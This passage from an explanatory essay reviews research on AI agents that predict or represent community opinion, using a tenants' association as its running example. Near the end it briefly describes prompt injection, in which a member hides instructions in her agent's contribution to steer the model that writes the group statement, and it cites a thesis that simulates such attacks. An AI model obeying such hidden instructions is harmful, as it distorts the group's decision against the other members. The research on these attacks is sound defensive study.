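| Members' real first choices | 28 | 30 | 42 | |
| Agent A | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.38 |
| Agent B | 28 | 37 | 35 | 0.07 |
| An even split | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.087 |

Agent A names the most popular choice correctly, but it misplaces 38 answers out of 100 and makes a divided building look nearly unanimous. Agent B gets the most popular choice wrong but misplaces only seven answers. If a test scored only the most common answer, A would pass and B would fail. That test would suit someone who wants to predict the winner, but B is much more useful to a builder who wants to know how much opposition to expect.

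However, B's small distance is less impressive than it looks, because splitting the answers evenly does almost as well and requires no knowledge of the tenants.

An agent can also be accurate about a whole community but wrong about the groups within it. If it predicts 58 per cent support for the renovation among both owners and renters, its distance is zero for the whole association, but 0.22 for the owners and 0.18 for the renters. Even an agent that matches the real answers to each question separately can combine them in ways that no real tenant does. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) therefore checks whether simulated respondents fall into the same clusters as real ones. For single questions, it uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure that is lower when two distributions are closer.

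### From silicon samples to opinion benchmarks

Argyle and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "silicon samples" in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short life descriptions based on real participants in American election surveys, and had it complete a sentence about how each had voted. In the simulation, 39 per cent voted for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40 per cent of the real participants. The match was worse for Donald Trump in 2020, with 47 per cent in the simulation and 41 per cent among the real participants.

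Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) focused mainly on the opinions a model expresses by default. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* they built OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models' answers and those of the groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers told the models which group to speak for.

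Anthropic's *Towards measuring the representation of subjective global opinions in language models* (2023) extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys. By default, the model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. When prompted to take another country's perspective, the model gave answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes reflected stereotypes.

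Enthusiasm for silicon samples cooled a little after Bisbee and colleagues (2024) published *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* They found that ChatGPT's answers resembled those of real Americans on average but varied less than theirs did. The results also changed with the wording of the prompt and over a few months.

These studies mix the question of whether a model's own opinions match a group's with the question of whether it can predict the group's opinions. A model can predict the tenants' opinions well even if its own differ, just as a good pollster can. For a community agent that only reports the tenants' opinions, the model's own matter only if they distort the prediction.

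### SimBench

The largest comparison of predictions so far comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, which combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Besides opinion surveys, it covers moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality questionnaires. The researchers tested 45 models and scored them against the even split:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD(people, model)}}{\text{TVD(people, even split)}}\right)$$

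A perfect prediction scores 100, predicting an even split scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. In the example of the three plans, agent B scores 19 and agent A scores −338. A's score is extreme because the tenants' real answers are close to an even split, which makes the denominator tiny. SimBench avoids this by using the average denominator for the whole dataset.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 40.8, meaning it closed about 40 per cent of the gap between guessing an even split and matching the group's actual answers. Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than guessing an even split. Scores generally rose with model size, so newer models have probably improved on these results. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made almost no difference to its score.

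Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on OpinionQA, well above its average, but only 44 on GlobalOpinionQA. The two datasets differ in their questions as well as their countries, so the gap doesn't establish that models know Americans better. Models were generally better at predicting stated opinions than choices. On risky bets, ratings of jokes and a questionnaire about manipulating other people, even the best models were often less accurate than a guess that people split evenly among the answers.

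In 6,343 of the test cases, Hu and colleagues named a particular group, such as people aged 30 to 49, and compared the model's score for that group with its score for the general population on the same question.

| Group defined by | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
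| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller. But the ranking is a problem for community agents, because the models did worst at predicting religious and political communities, which are among the most likely to want a spokesperson.

Across eight models, scores on SimBench had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Eight models is a small sample, and large models tend to be good at everything, but the results fit the idea that predicting a group's views depends on knowing a lot about the group. If so, a model should do better with American Catholics, about whom people have written a great deal, than with the tenants of one building.

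The study also found that making models helpful can make their predictions worse. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests and give answers people like. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but the gain shrank as disagreement grew and eventually became a loss.

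Hu and colleagues measure disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers divide evenly between the options. Instruction tuning began to reduce accuracy at an entropy of around 0.8. The owners' split of 80 to 20 has an entropy of 0.72, and the whole association's split of 58 to 42 has an entropy of 0.98. Instruction tuning would therefore tend to improve a model's report of the owners' views but worsen its report of the whole association's, and a community most needs an accurate report when it is closely divided.

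### A European test against simple statistics

An even split between answers is an easy baseline to beat. Anyone who wants to know what older Norwegians think about a policy can usually look up what Norwegians in general think and start from there. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) uses the national figure as its starting point.

Imam fine-tuned a language model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries. Each result shows how one group, such as women in a certain age band, answered one question. The model receives a reference distribution, usually the national result for the same question, and predicts how the group's answers will differ from it. Imam compared its predictions with the national figure and with a simple statistical model, which adds to that figure the group's typical difference on earlier questions.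 He gave the same information to two general-purpose models from Anthropic.

| | Answers misplaced, familiar opinion surveys | Answers misplaced, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imam's model | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.1% | 3.3% |

On the familiar surveys (newer editions of surveys in the training data), the three models performed equally well, and the statistical model misplaced 6.8 per cent. On new questions, whose wording was not in the training data, the general-purpose models were clearly better. The errors in the second column are smaller, probably because groups were closer to the national result on those questions, so there was less to predict.

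These distances are much smaller than SimBench's modest scores would suggest, largely because the models started from the national result. On the full set of 278 new questions, repeating that result misplaced 5.6 per cent of answers. The statistical model reduced this to 5.1 per cent, and Imam's fine-tuned model to 4.5. Most of the accuracy therefore came from a survey of real people, and the fine-tuned model removed about a fifth of the remaining error.

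It did better at predicting whether a group would be above or below the national figure. When the difference was too large to be sampling noise, it got the direction right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the statistical model and 79 to 83 per cent for the Claude models, depending on the model and prompt.

For questions that surveys repeat, an even simpler method can be more accurate than a fine-tuned model. It adds the last known gap between a group and the whole country to the new national figure. One test used 2,145 results from surveys that took place after the release of the model Imam had fine-tuned, and most of the questions had appeared in earlier editions. The simple method misplaced 4.1 per cent of answers and his model misplaced 4.6. The Claude models did slightly better than both, at 3.7 to 3.9 per cent. If support for last year's roof repairs was 22 points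 higher among the association's owners than among all its members, it might be hard to predict the owners' support this year more accurately than by adding 22 points to the overall figure.

The model's predictions also depend heavily on the reference it is given. Imam used it to simulate how passengers would respond to the closure of a metro section. With a conventional estimate as its reference, the model predicted that 11.8 per cent of affected passengers would change their behaviour. Without a reference, it predicted 45 per cent, and its answers hardly changed with the length of the delay. The closure hasn't happened yet, so nobody can say which prediction is right, but a forecast that varies this much with its reference would be a poor basis for a community's bargaining position.

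Imam founded the company that sells a platform based on the model. He hasn't released the model or its training data, or named his sources, so other researchers can't reproduce the results exactly. He does report comparisons that favour his competitors and the simpler methods, which is some reassurance that he didn't choose only flattering ones.

Even a perfect national model would not let a local agent reliably predict the views of one building. Suppose the model correctly predicts that half of a country's renters would support a renovation like this one. If the building's 55 renters were a random draw from that population, their support would fall between about 37 and 63 per cent in 95 out of 100 such buildings by chance alone. They aren't a random draw, because they all live with the same damp and the same chairman.

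### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* proposes testing whether a model can predict a group's answers to one question from its answers to others. The evaluator gives the model the group's demographic profile and its real answers to some questions, then asks what percentage of the group will choose each answer to an unseen question. In the project's example, the evaluator tells the model that 70 per cent of urban American women aged 18 to 25 find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable and that 40 per cent are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model then has to predict the women's answers about bonds with AI chatbots. The evaluator scores the model by comparing its predicted percentages with the real ones.

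The framework has three criteria. Accuracy is whether the model predicts the opinion patterns of specific groups, adaptability is whether it can update its predictions when it gets new information about a group, and representativeness is whether it performs equally well across populations. The project is using "representativeness" in yet another sense here. A model could meet the last criterion by being equally bad for everyone, so that criterion is useful only alongside accuracy.

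Despite its name, the framework tests predictions about demographic segments, not individuals. A vendor could therefore advertise a high "digital twin" score to Ana even if nobody had tested whether the model could predict her vote.

The real answers come from the project's Global Dialogues. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, describes these as structured online deliberations, held every two months, with people from over 70 countries. Some of the questions she reports had just over 1,000 respondents, or about 15 per country if the countries were equally represented. A segment as narrow as young urban women in one country might contain only a few people, and a model's predictions could be far from their answers simply because the sample is so small. SimBench avoids combining several traits for this reason. Pooling several rounds would help, but only for questions that the project repeats.

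The project plans a leaderboard but doesn't seem to have published any results as of October 2026. A leaderboard also wouldn't settle how accurate a model needs to be. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) points out that institutions have no shared standard for "representative enough".

### Predicting a community standard

Sometimes a community agent has to report a standard instead of the distribution of members' views. Courts in many countries judge carelessness by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Scholars disagree about whether this means what ordinary people think or what they ought to think, but either way the standard need not match any actual person's opinion. For example, if half the tenants rate the failure to salt an icy path at 5 on a scale of blame and the other half rate it at 15, the average is 10, even though no tenant gave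 that rating.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tests whether language models can estimate such standards. Arbel repeated three published studies of how lay people judge legal questions, with models as the participants. He had each model play many invented people and used a new session for each judgment or pair of related ratings, so that the model couldn't adjust its answers to be consistent across scenarios.

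In the first study, participants used a 21-point scale to rate the negligence of someone who could have prevented an accident by taking a precaution. The cases varied in how common the precaution was and whether its cost was justified.

| Increase in negligence rating when | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of others take the precaution, instead of 10% | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| The precaution is cheap enough to be worth taking | 1.11 | 4.41 |

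Legal textbooks emphasise costs, but people cared much more about what others do, and so did the models. This suggests that the models had learned something about lay judgment besides legal doctrine. However, they exaggerated both effects. People gave common practice about 4.5 times as much weight as cost, while the models gave it only 2.2 times as much. (The effect of cost on the human ratings was small enough to be due to chance.)

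In the study of consent, a shop assistant lies to a customer, either about what the product is or about whether it earns reward points he wants. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but they also thought he had consented more fully when told that lie. Most of the models reproduced this odd pattern, which Arbel counts as a success because he is testing whether the models' ratings move in the same direction as people's.

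An agent that has to state the community's verdict needs to match people's rating of each case, as well as which case they rate higher. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average rating of consent after the lie about points was 4.72, slightly towards saying that the customer had consented. The models' average was 2.42, strongly towards saying that the customer hadn't. A judge who relied on the models would be right about which lie does more damage to consent, but wrong about whether people think this customer consented.

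Running the models more times, for nearly 10,000 simulated judgments in all, gives a more precise estimate of their answers but adds no information about the community. The original studies appeared several years before the models, so the results may have been in their training data. The models exaggerated the effects, which suggests that they weren't simply reproducing the published numbers, but the training data may still have helped them predict the direction of the effects.

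Arbel recommends using the models as judges use a dictionary, to check an intuition they remain free to override. He also describes the models' "majoritarian bent", a tendency to favour common patterns over rare ones. This helps in finding a widely shared standard, but it is a serious fault in an agent that should also convey how people differ.

### Flattening and misportrayal

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) give the best-known account of that fault in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. A model flattens a group when it erases the variation within it. If it answers 55 times as a renter and opposes the renovation every time, it matches the renters' majority but leaves out the 22 who are in favour. Misportraying a group means describing it as outsiders imagine it. The model might say that renters fear higher rents,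 as owners assume, when the renters' real objection is to moving out for three months.

They argue that both faults come from how developers train language models. Text seldom comes with a label identifying its author, so a model learns what to associate with "renter" partly from people who aren't renters. Training also rewards likely answers, which favours a group's most typical view. They tested this in studies with 3,200 participants, covering 16 demographic identities and four models. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, while outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. In some cases the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' answers than to the members' own.

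This result is more worrying than a large gap on a survey because a survey score may not reveal it. An agent could correctly report that 40 per cent of renters are in favour, then explain the views of the other 60 per cent with reasons that the owners made up. If the builder relies on that explanation and promises to freeze the rent, he won't have addressed the renters' actual concerns.

Other studies also find too little variation in simulated answers, as with the Columbia twins of real people. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), simulated answers about trust in health care clustered around the middle of the scale. On two questions, the simulated respondents were also about 1.4 standard deviations less distrustful than real people. An agent with that bias would poorly represent patients with a grievance against a hospital.

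Flattening may not be built into language models. Hu and colleagues trace much of the problem to instruction tuning. In their account, learning to predict text encourages a model to cover the whole range of what people write, while instruction tuning encourages it to concentrate on one well-liked answer. Their results for questions that divide people fit this explanation. If they are right, flattening is partly a side effect of building assistants, and a developer who wants a simulator could train it differently. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) likewise treats simulating people as a separate problem from making an assistant behave well.

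### What helps

The easiest remedy for flattening is to ask the model what percentage of a group, such as renters, holds each view, instead of asking it to play a member of the group. Hu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models predicted groups' answers much better when they stated percentages than when the researchers read the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. But asking for percentages doesn't correct a model that describes the group's reasons as an outsider would.

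When an agent does have to speak as a member of a group, small changes to the prompt can help. As Arbel notes, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson got answers closer to those of real members by giving the persona a name typical of the group, and more varied answers by adding randomness. But the added variety may not match the group's actual spread of views. If 40 per cent of renters are in favour of something, a model that picks "in favour" or "against" at random for each renter will show plenty of disagreement but put support at about 50 per cent.

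Describing people in greater detail may not make a model's simulated answers more accurate, because a long invented biography may just give the model more material for a stereotype. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that richer descriptions made simulated answers more progressive, which it calls a "blue-shift". Imam cites cross-national tests in which a model's assumptions about a person's country didn't change when researchers added detail about the person.

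Fine-tuning on real survey distributions, which trains the model on how groups actually divide, has better evidence behind it. Imam's model is one example. He also describes SOCRATES, a model that other researchers trained on 2.9 million individual responses from social-science experiments. Its predicted distributions for studies it hadn't seen were 26 per cent better than those of its base model.

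Not all training on human data works this well. Centaur, a model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, scored 8.5 on SimBench, while an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 16.6. Centaur was better at preserving disagreement, but the ordinary version made up for this by following the instructions better. Base models aren't a solution yet either, as the best of them scored 15.9.

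Fine-tuning can also make predictions worse on unfamiliar surveys. When Imam tried an earlier version of his model on a transit operator's survey, its adjustments raised the share of misplaced answers from 5.1 to 6.2 per cent. He therefore added a rule that uses a sample of a survey's questions to determine when to apply the adjustments and when to return the reference unchanged. On that survey, the rule kept the model's prediction for only 2 per cent of results.

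A community agent would need a similar rule, and real answers from the community to test the model against. For a country, past surveys can provide those answers. The tenants' association may have to collect its own, and testing the model would require asking so many of its 100 members that the association could probably ask all of them about the renovation instead.

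## Do many personal agents add up to a representative of their community?

If every tenant had a personal agent, the association could count the agents' votes. But the count would not always improve if each agent knew its own tenant better.

The agents that follow the majority among owners or renters, for example, are right for 69 of the 100 members, but they turn a 58 to 42 majority in favour into a 45 to 55 defeat because they wrongly count nine owners as in favour and 22 renters as against. If a vendor instead shuffled the members' real votes and dealt them out to the agents at random, the count would be exactly 58 to 42, because the mistakes in the two directions would balance. But these agents would be useless to Ana, since each would have only about a 51 per cent chance (0.58² + 0.42²) of voting as its own member would.

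### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose instead that each agent has a 20 per cent chance of voting wrongly, whatever the other agents do. On average, 46.4 of the supporters' 58 agents will vote in favour, along with 8.4 of the opponents' 42, which makes 54.8. The larger camp has more votes to lose, so random errors pull the count towards an even split. If p is the real share in favour and e is the error rate, the expected share is

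$$p'=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

The lead over half shrinks from 8 points to 4.8. Chance also typically moves the count by about four votes either way, so the renovation fails to win a majority about one time in seven. Among 10,000 voters who split the same way, chance matters so little that the agents would almost never back the wrong side. Anyone who knows the error rate can work back from 54.8 to 58.

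This works only if errors are equally common on both sides. If the agents are wrong for 30 per cent of supporters and 10 per cent of opponents, they are still right for about 78 members, but the expected count is 45 to 55 against the renovation. A bigger community doesn't help, because errors that mostly favour one side don't cancel out.

Agents can also make the same mistake together, for example because they run on the same model and it misreads the builder's quote. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people in one village, who tend to answer alike. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two agents, then n agents are worth only this many independent ones:

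$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average varies around its expected value. The average of n independent errors has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single error. A correlation of r between each pair of errors multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each agent's error tends to move with those of the other n − 1.

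If the correlation between agents' errors, r, is only 0.05, 1,000 agents are about as informative as 20 independent ones. A million agents would be little better, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/r. If each of 1,000 agents is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the share in favour typically differs from its expected value by about 1.3 points when their errors are independent and by about 9 points when r is 0.05. An error of 9 points would turn an expected 55 per cent in favour into 46 per cent.

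Agents can make the same mistakes even if they don't share a model. Lavi expects voting agents to get their information mainly from digital media, and worries that this would make fast, large-scale manipulation easier. For example, one false story about the builder could mislead every agent in the association on the same afternoon.

The interview that teaches an agent its owner's views can have the same effect. Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a parent whose agent interviews her about banning social media for under-15s. She leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Opening every interview with the same question would skew the whole community's answers.

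### Who has an agent

Even perfect agents give the wrong result if too few people in one group have them. Suppose all 55 renters sign up but only 15 of the 45 owners do, and those 15 split like the other owners. The agents vote 34 in favour and 36 against. The association could give the owners' votes more weight, as survey researchers do. But that works only if the owners who signed up think like those who didn't, and members who accept unequal weights in a survey may not accept them in a ballot.

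Lavi's plan to give every citizen an agent would avoid the problem, but Lavi worries most that someone in power would have to set it up, and so give that power away. If having an agent is optional, the people who have one will probably be more comfortable with AI than their neighbours. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, people who had used AI more or felt more positive about it were more satisfied with having an agent speak for them. Low and Duys point out that one person could also send several agents to an open platform.

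### Augmented democracy

In 2018 César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which software agents would let citizens take part in many more decisions than elections allow. A voter who likes half of a party's proposals has to accept the rest, but an agent could help her judge each one separately.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested the idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), using models that are now long out of date. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website had repeatedly chosen between pairs of policies from a list of 67, drawn from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers described each volunteer by traits such as age, sex, education, politics and location. They fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices.

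The best model was right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The models also tended to beat a rule that always matched left-wing volunteers with Lula's proposals and conservatives with Bolsonaro's. But because the researchers split the data by person, the models apparently had only a demographic description of each volunteer in the test half, which would make these "digital twins" demographic personas.

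All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for volunteers with a college education than for those without, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Such uneven errors can change the total when the agents' outputs are added up.

To test predictions at the population level, Gudiño and colleagues treated the 267 volunteers as the whole population and measured how well a random sample, such as 53 people, could recover everyone's preferences. The sample plus a model's predictions came closer than the sample alone. This is a good reason to use a model to fill the gaps in a poll, but a weaker reason to replace the poll, because the estimate still included the real choices of the people in the sample.

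Gudiño-Rosero's later thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, moves from citizens to parties. It builds agents for several Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records, then has the agents from one party deliberate. It tests whether the resulting statements cover a wider range of the party's internal views than its official communications do. The thesis points out that a developer can check a personal agent against what the person says, but a party agent has to combine conflicting views without losing their variety.

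### When agents respond to each other

In a simple ballot, one agent's mistake affects only one vote, but if the agents talk first, the mistake can spread. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* cites an experiment in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own views as they debated, and another in which groups of agents developed biases that no single agent had.

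*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) examines whether better predictions of individuals lead to better predictions of the group. The main data are 9,455 published simulations, each with 32 language-model agents that revised a yes-or-no opinion over eight rounds. Itkin fitted small statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion. Itkin then ran these models from the starting opinions, feeding each round's predictions into the next, and compared the group's average opinion with that in the original simulation.

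Giving the statistical model the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved its predictions of individuals in all 16 settings. On new questions, this also reduced the average error in the predicted share of the group in favour by about 1.6 percentage points. Adding each agent's past opinions improved the individual predictions in 15 of the 16 settings but made no clear difference to the group forecast.

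In one setting, the two measures moved in opposite directions.

| What the statistical model used | Error for individuals (log loss) | Error in the group's share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own opinions | 0.224 | 9 points |
| Also the group's average | 0.183 | 21 points |
| Also the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 27 points |

Log loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to what happened, so lower is better. The model that was worst at predicting individuals was best at predicting the group. Itkin picked this case after seeing the results because the reversal was so clear. It therefore shows that a reversal can happen, but not that it is common.

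Itkin uses a standard inequality to set an upper limit on the group error, based on the sum of the individual errors over all agents and rounds. More accurate individual predictions lower this limit, but the group error can still rise while staying below it. The study simulates only language-model agents, so it can't show how closely a society of agents would follow a human one. But it does mean that a vendor who has tested each tenant's agent separately must also test what the agents do together.

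### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where agents deliberate on behalf of their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site works and what happened when people used it. At the time of writing, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

A user's agent first interviews her and stores what it learns as a text memory she can read. It goes through the open deliberations on a schedule she sets and joins those where it rates its memory as sufficient to represent her. It writes an opinion for her, ranks the group statements that agents have proposed, and may propose one of its own. The platform uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings, as the Habermas Machine does, and recalculates the winner whenever anything changes. The user can edit her agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and can have the agent interview her about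 a topic before it contributes.

Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within a deliberation were. They converted each text into a list of numbers and compared the lists using cosine similarity, which gets closer to 1 as two texts become more similar.

| Source of the opinion | Opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt agent, from memory | 766 | 0.745 |
| Agent that the user runs elsewhere | 107 | 0.747 |
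| Habermolt agent, after a topic interview | 33 | 0.649 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from longer memories were no more distinctive and, if anything, were slightly more similar.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because there were only 33 opinions after interviews and users who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. Similar opinions also aren't necessarily errors, since users may really agree. More worryingly, the opinions of agents that users ran elsewhere were just as alike, though those agents presumably used a wider range of models. This suggests that switching suppliers may not be enough to protect against shared errors, even if competition between suppliers reduces the risk of manipulation, as Gudiño and colleagues hoped.

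The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten of the deliberations. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, acted as judges. For each agent, a judge decided whether a statement fitted the agent's profile and opinion better than a baseline statement. Each judge also rated how actionable the statement was, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

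| Method | Preferred to the baseline (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) | Actionable (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| A single model, with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a designer has to trade specificity for representativeness. A statement that specifies who must do what by when will lose some agents' support, so the winner tends to be vague. This is plausible, but the Anthropic judge rated the specific statement almost as representative as Habermolt's own, so the large trade-off appears with only one of the two judges. No user rated any of the statements.

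Users could correct their agents, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. A weekly email even showed each user the recent action most likely to misrepresent her. Low and Duys think people don't bother to check when the outcome changes nothing, so tenants facing a bill for 3,000 euros might be more careful.

Even a conscientious user would leave some errors uncorrected. When she corrects her agent, the correction goes into its memory and affects its future opinions, but it doesn't change the opinions the agent has already given in other deliberations. She has to find those herself, and a more active agent gives her more to find.

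### Why people tell their agents too little

Briefing an agent takes effort, and Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use game theory to work out how much of it people would make. In their model, two members each want some value θ, such as a sum to spend. An agent starts from a default μ, its assumption about people in general, and expects to report

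$$E[\theta']=\lambda(\alpha)\,\theta+\big(1-\lambda(\alpha)\big)\,\mu$$

Here α is how much the member reveals, and λ is the resulting weight on what she really wants. This weight rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two reports. Each member wants the decision to be close to her own θ, but she also prefers to reveal less.

Suppose Boris and Clara have to decide how much to spend per flat on new windows. The model's default is 3,000 euros, and each of them reveals enough for a weight of one half.

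| Boris wants | Clara wants | Decision if they speak for themselves | Decision through agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |

When Boris and Clara are on opposite sides of the default, their agents' errors cancel. When both are on the same side, the errors add up, and the decision is 2,000 euros too low. Boris then gets exactly what he wanted, even though his agent misreported it, while the decision moves further from what Clara wanted.

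The members' incentives make this worse. If Boris and Clara differ from the model's default in the same direction, Boris can leave the explaining to Clara, because anything her agent says also pulls the decision his way. If they differ in opposite directions, each has to counter the other, so both reveal more. A group whose members all differ from the default in the same direction therefore fares worst. If renters' views are further from the default than owners' views, the renters' agents will all tend to understate those views in the same way.

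Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of the members' squared distances from the decision is never smaller with agents than without. Agents can still be worthwhile if attending in person is enough of a burden. For each member, that burden has to be at least the square of the gap between the decisions made with and without agents, plus the average burden of briefing an agent.

The model covers only two people who each care about one number, and Chen and colleagues haven't tested it on real users. Its result that nobody reveals everything also follows from their assumption that full disclosure would be infinitely burdensome. But the pull towards a shared default is consistent with the results from Habermolt, where opinions were more varied when users did a topic interview, which takes more effort.

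### Louder agents get more

When agents discuss before deciding, some can have more influence than others. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, by researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, measured this difference in influence.

The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents. On average, the simulated people rated their own group's rules 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective, but they also gave 3.97 to rules from a group where they had no agent. Because the simulated people were so easy to please, the researchers switched to dividing a budget between four priorities, where more for one means less for another.

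In 5,947 of these budget discussions, the study randomly varied what the simulated people told their agents, the order in which the agents spoke and the model behind each agent. A person had more influence if her agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated her preferences in numbers or spoke later in each round. Telling the agent to be more analytical made no difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least.

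A second experiment, with 6,000 discussions and only Google's Gemini models, measured the size of these effects. The researchers scored how close the final budget was to the one a person wanted, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. The score averaged 75.0 for a person's own group and 68.8 for groups in which she had no agent, so having an agent in the discussion raised it by about 6.2 points.

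| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

The difference between having a terse agent and a wordy one is more than half as large as the gain from having an agent at all. If Ana knows how to instruct her agent and her neighbour doesn't, their equal right to an agent won't give them equal influence. An organiser could fix the length of messages and rotate the speaking order. The researchers suggest speaking budgets, though nobody has tested their effect on representation. It would be harder to stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn.

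A dishonest member could go further and use prompt injection, hiding instructions in her agent's contribution for the model that writes the group's statement. One chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* simulates such attacks on a consensus-writing system to see how their success depends on their rhetoric and on how evenly opinion is split. In the pluralistic agents study, 80 per cent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the agents.

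### What people thought of their agents

The researchers recruited those 746 participants to match the American population on age, gender, race and party. Each participant tried three ways of setting a budget for an AI policy, such as dealing with deepfakes. In one, the participant joined a group discussion herself. In another, an agent interviewed her and then spoke for her in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed her and wrote the policy without any discussion. The other members of the group were always AI agents playing invented people.

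On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6, an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They judged the agent process about as fair as taking part themselves.

According to the paper's summary, agents recovered 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, based on the questionnaire participants filled in after each process. The share is about 58 per cent when calculated from the effect sizes for the final comparison, and 40 per cent from those for the ratings during the process. All three measures put the processes in the same order, but the share of the gap recovered depends heavily on when the researchers asked.

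Participants with less cooperative agents liked having an agent more, compared with speaking for themselves. One participant whose agent gave way felt the agent had been "steamrolled". Stubborn agents also get more of what their users want, so users have two reasons to demand them. If everyone does, nobody gains an advantage, and the group may find it harder to agree.

The closing survey included questions about trust in agents for communities, organisations and worldviews as well as individuals, but the experiment tested only agents for individuals. Each group had only one real person, so there was no community whose views could be compared with the final budget.

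### People who stay away don't hear the arguments

Supporters of deliberation value it partly because people change their minds when they hear each other's reasons. But Low and colleagues acknowledge that on Habermolt the human is absent from the stage where most of the discussion happens. So even if every agent were accurate and equally influential, the agents might add up people's opinions correctly without anyone having reconsidered them.

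The pluralistic agents study seems to address this, because participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. However, those represented by an agent gave ratings during the discussion, so they could presumably follow it. Some of the change may also be ordinary inconsistency.

Low and Duys accept that arguing things through teaches people skills that could decay if agents do it for them. They reply that agents are for decisions in which people already don't take part, because gathering everyone is impractical. This is a fair answer for tenants who never come to meetings, provided that those who do come don't start sending agents instead. They might, because it is easier. However, most participants in the study preferred to speak for themselves, and doubts about the agent's accuracy explained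 almost none of that preference.

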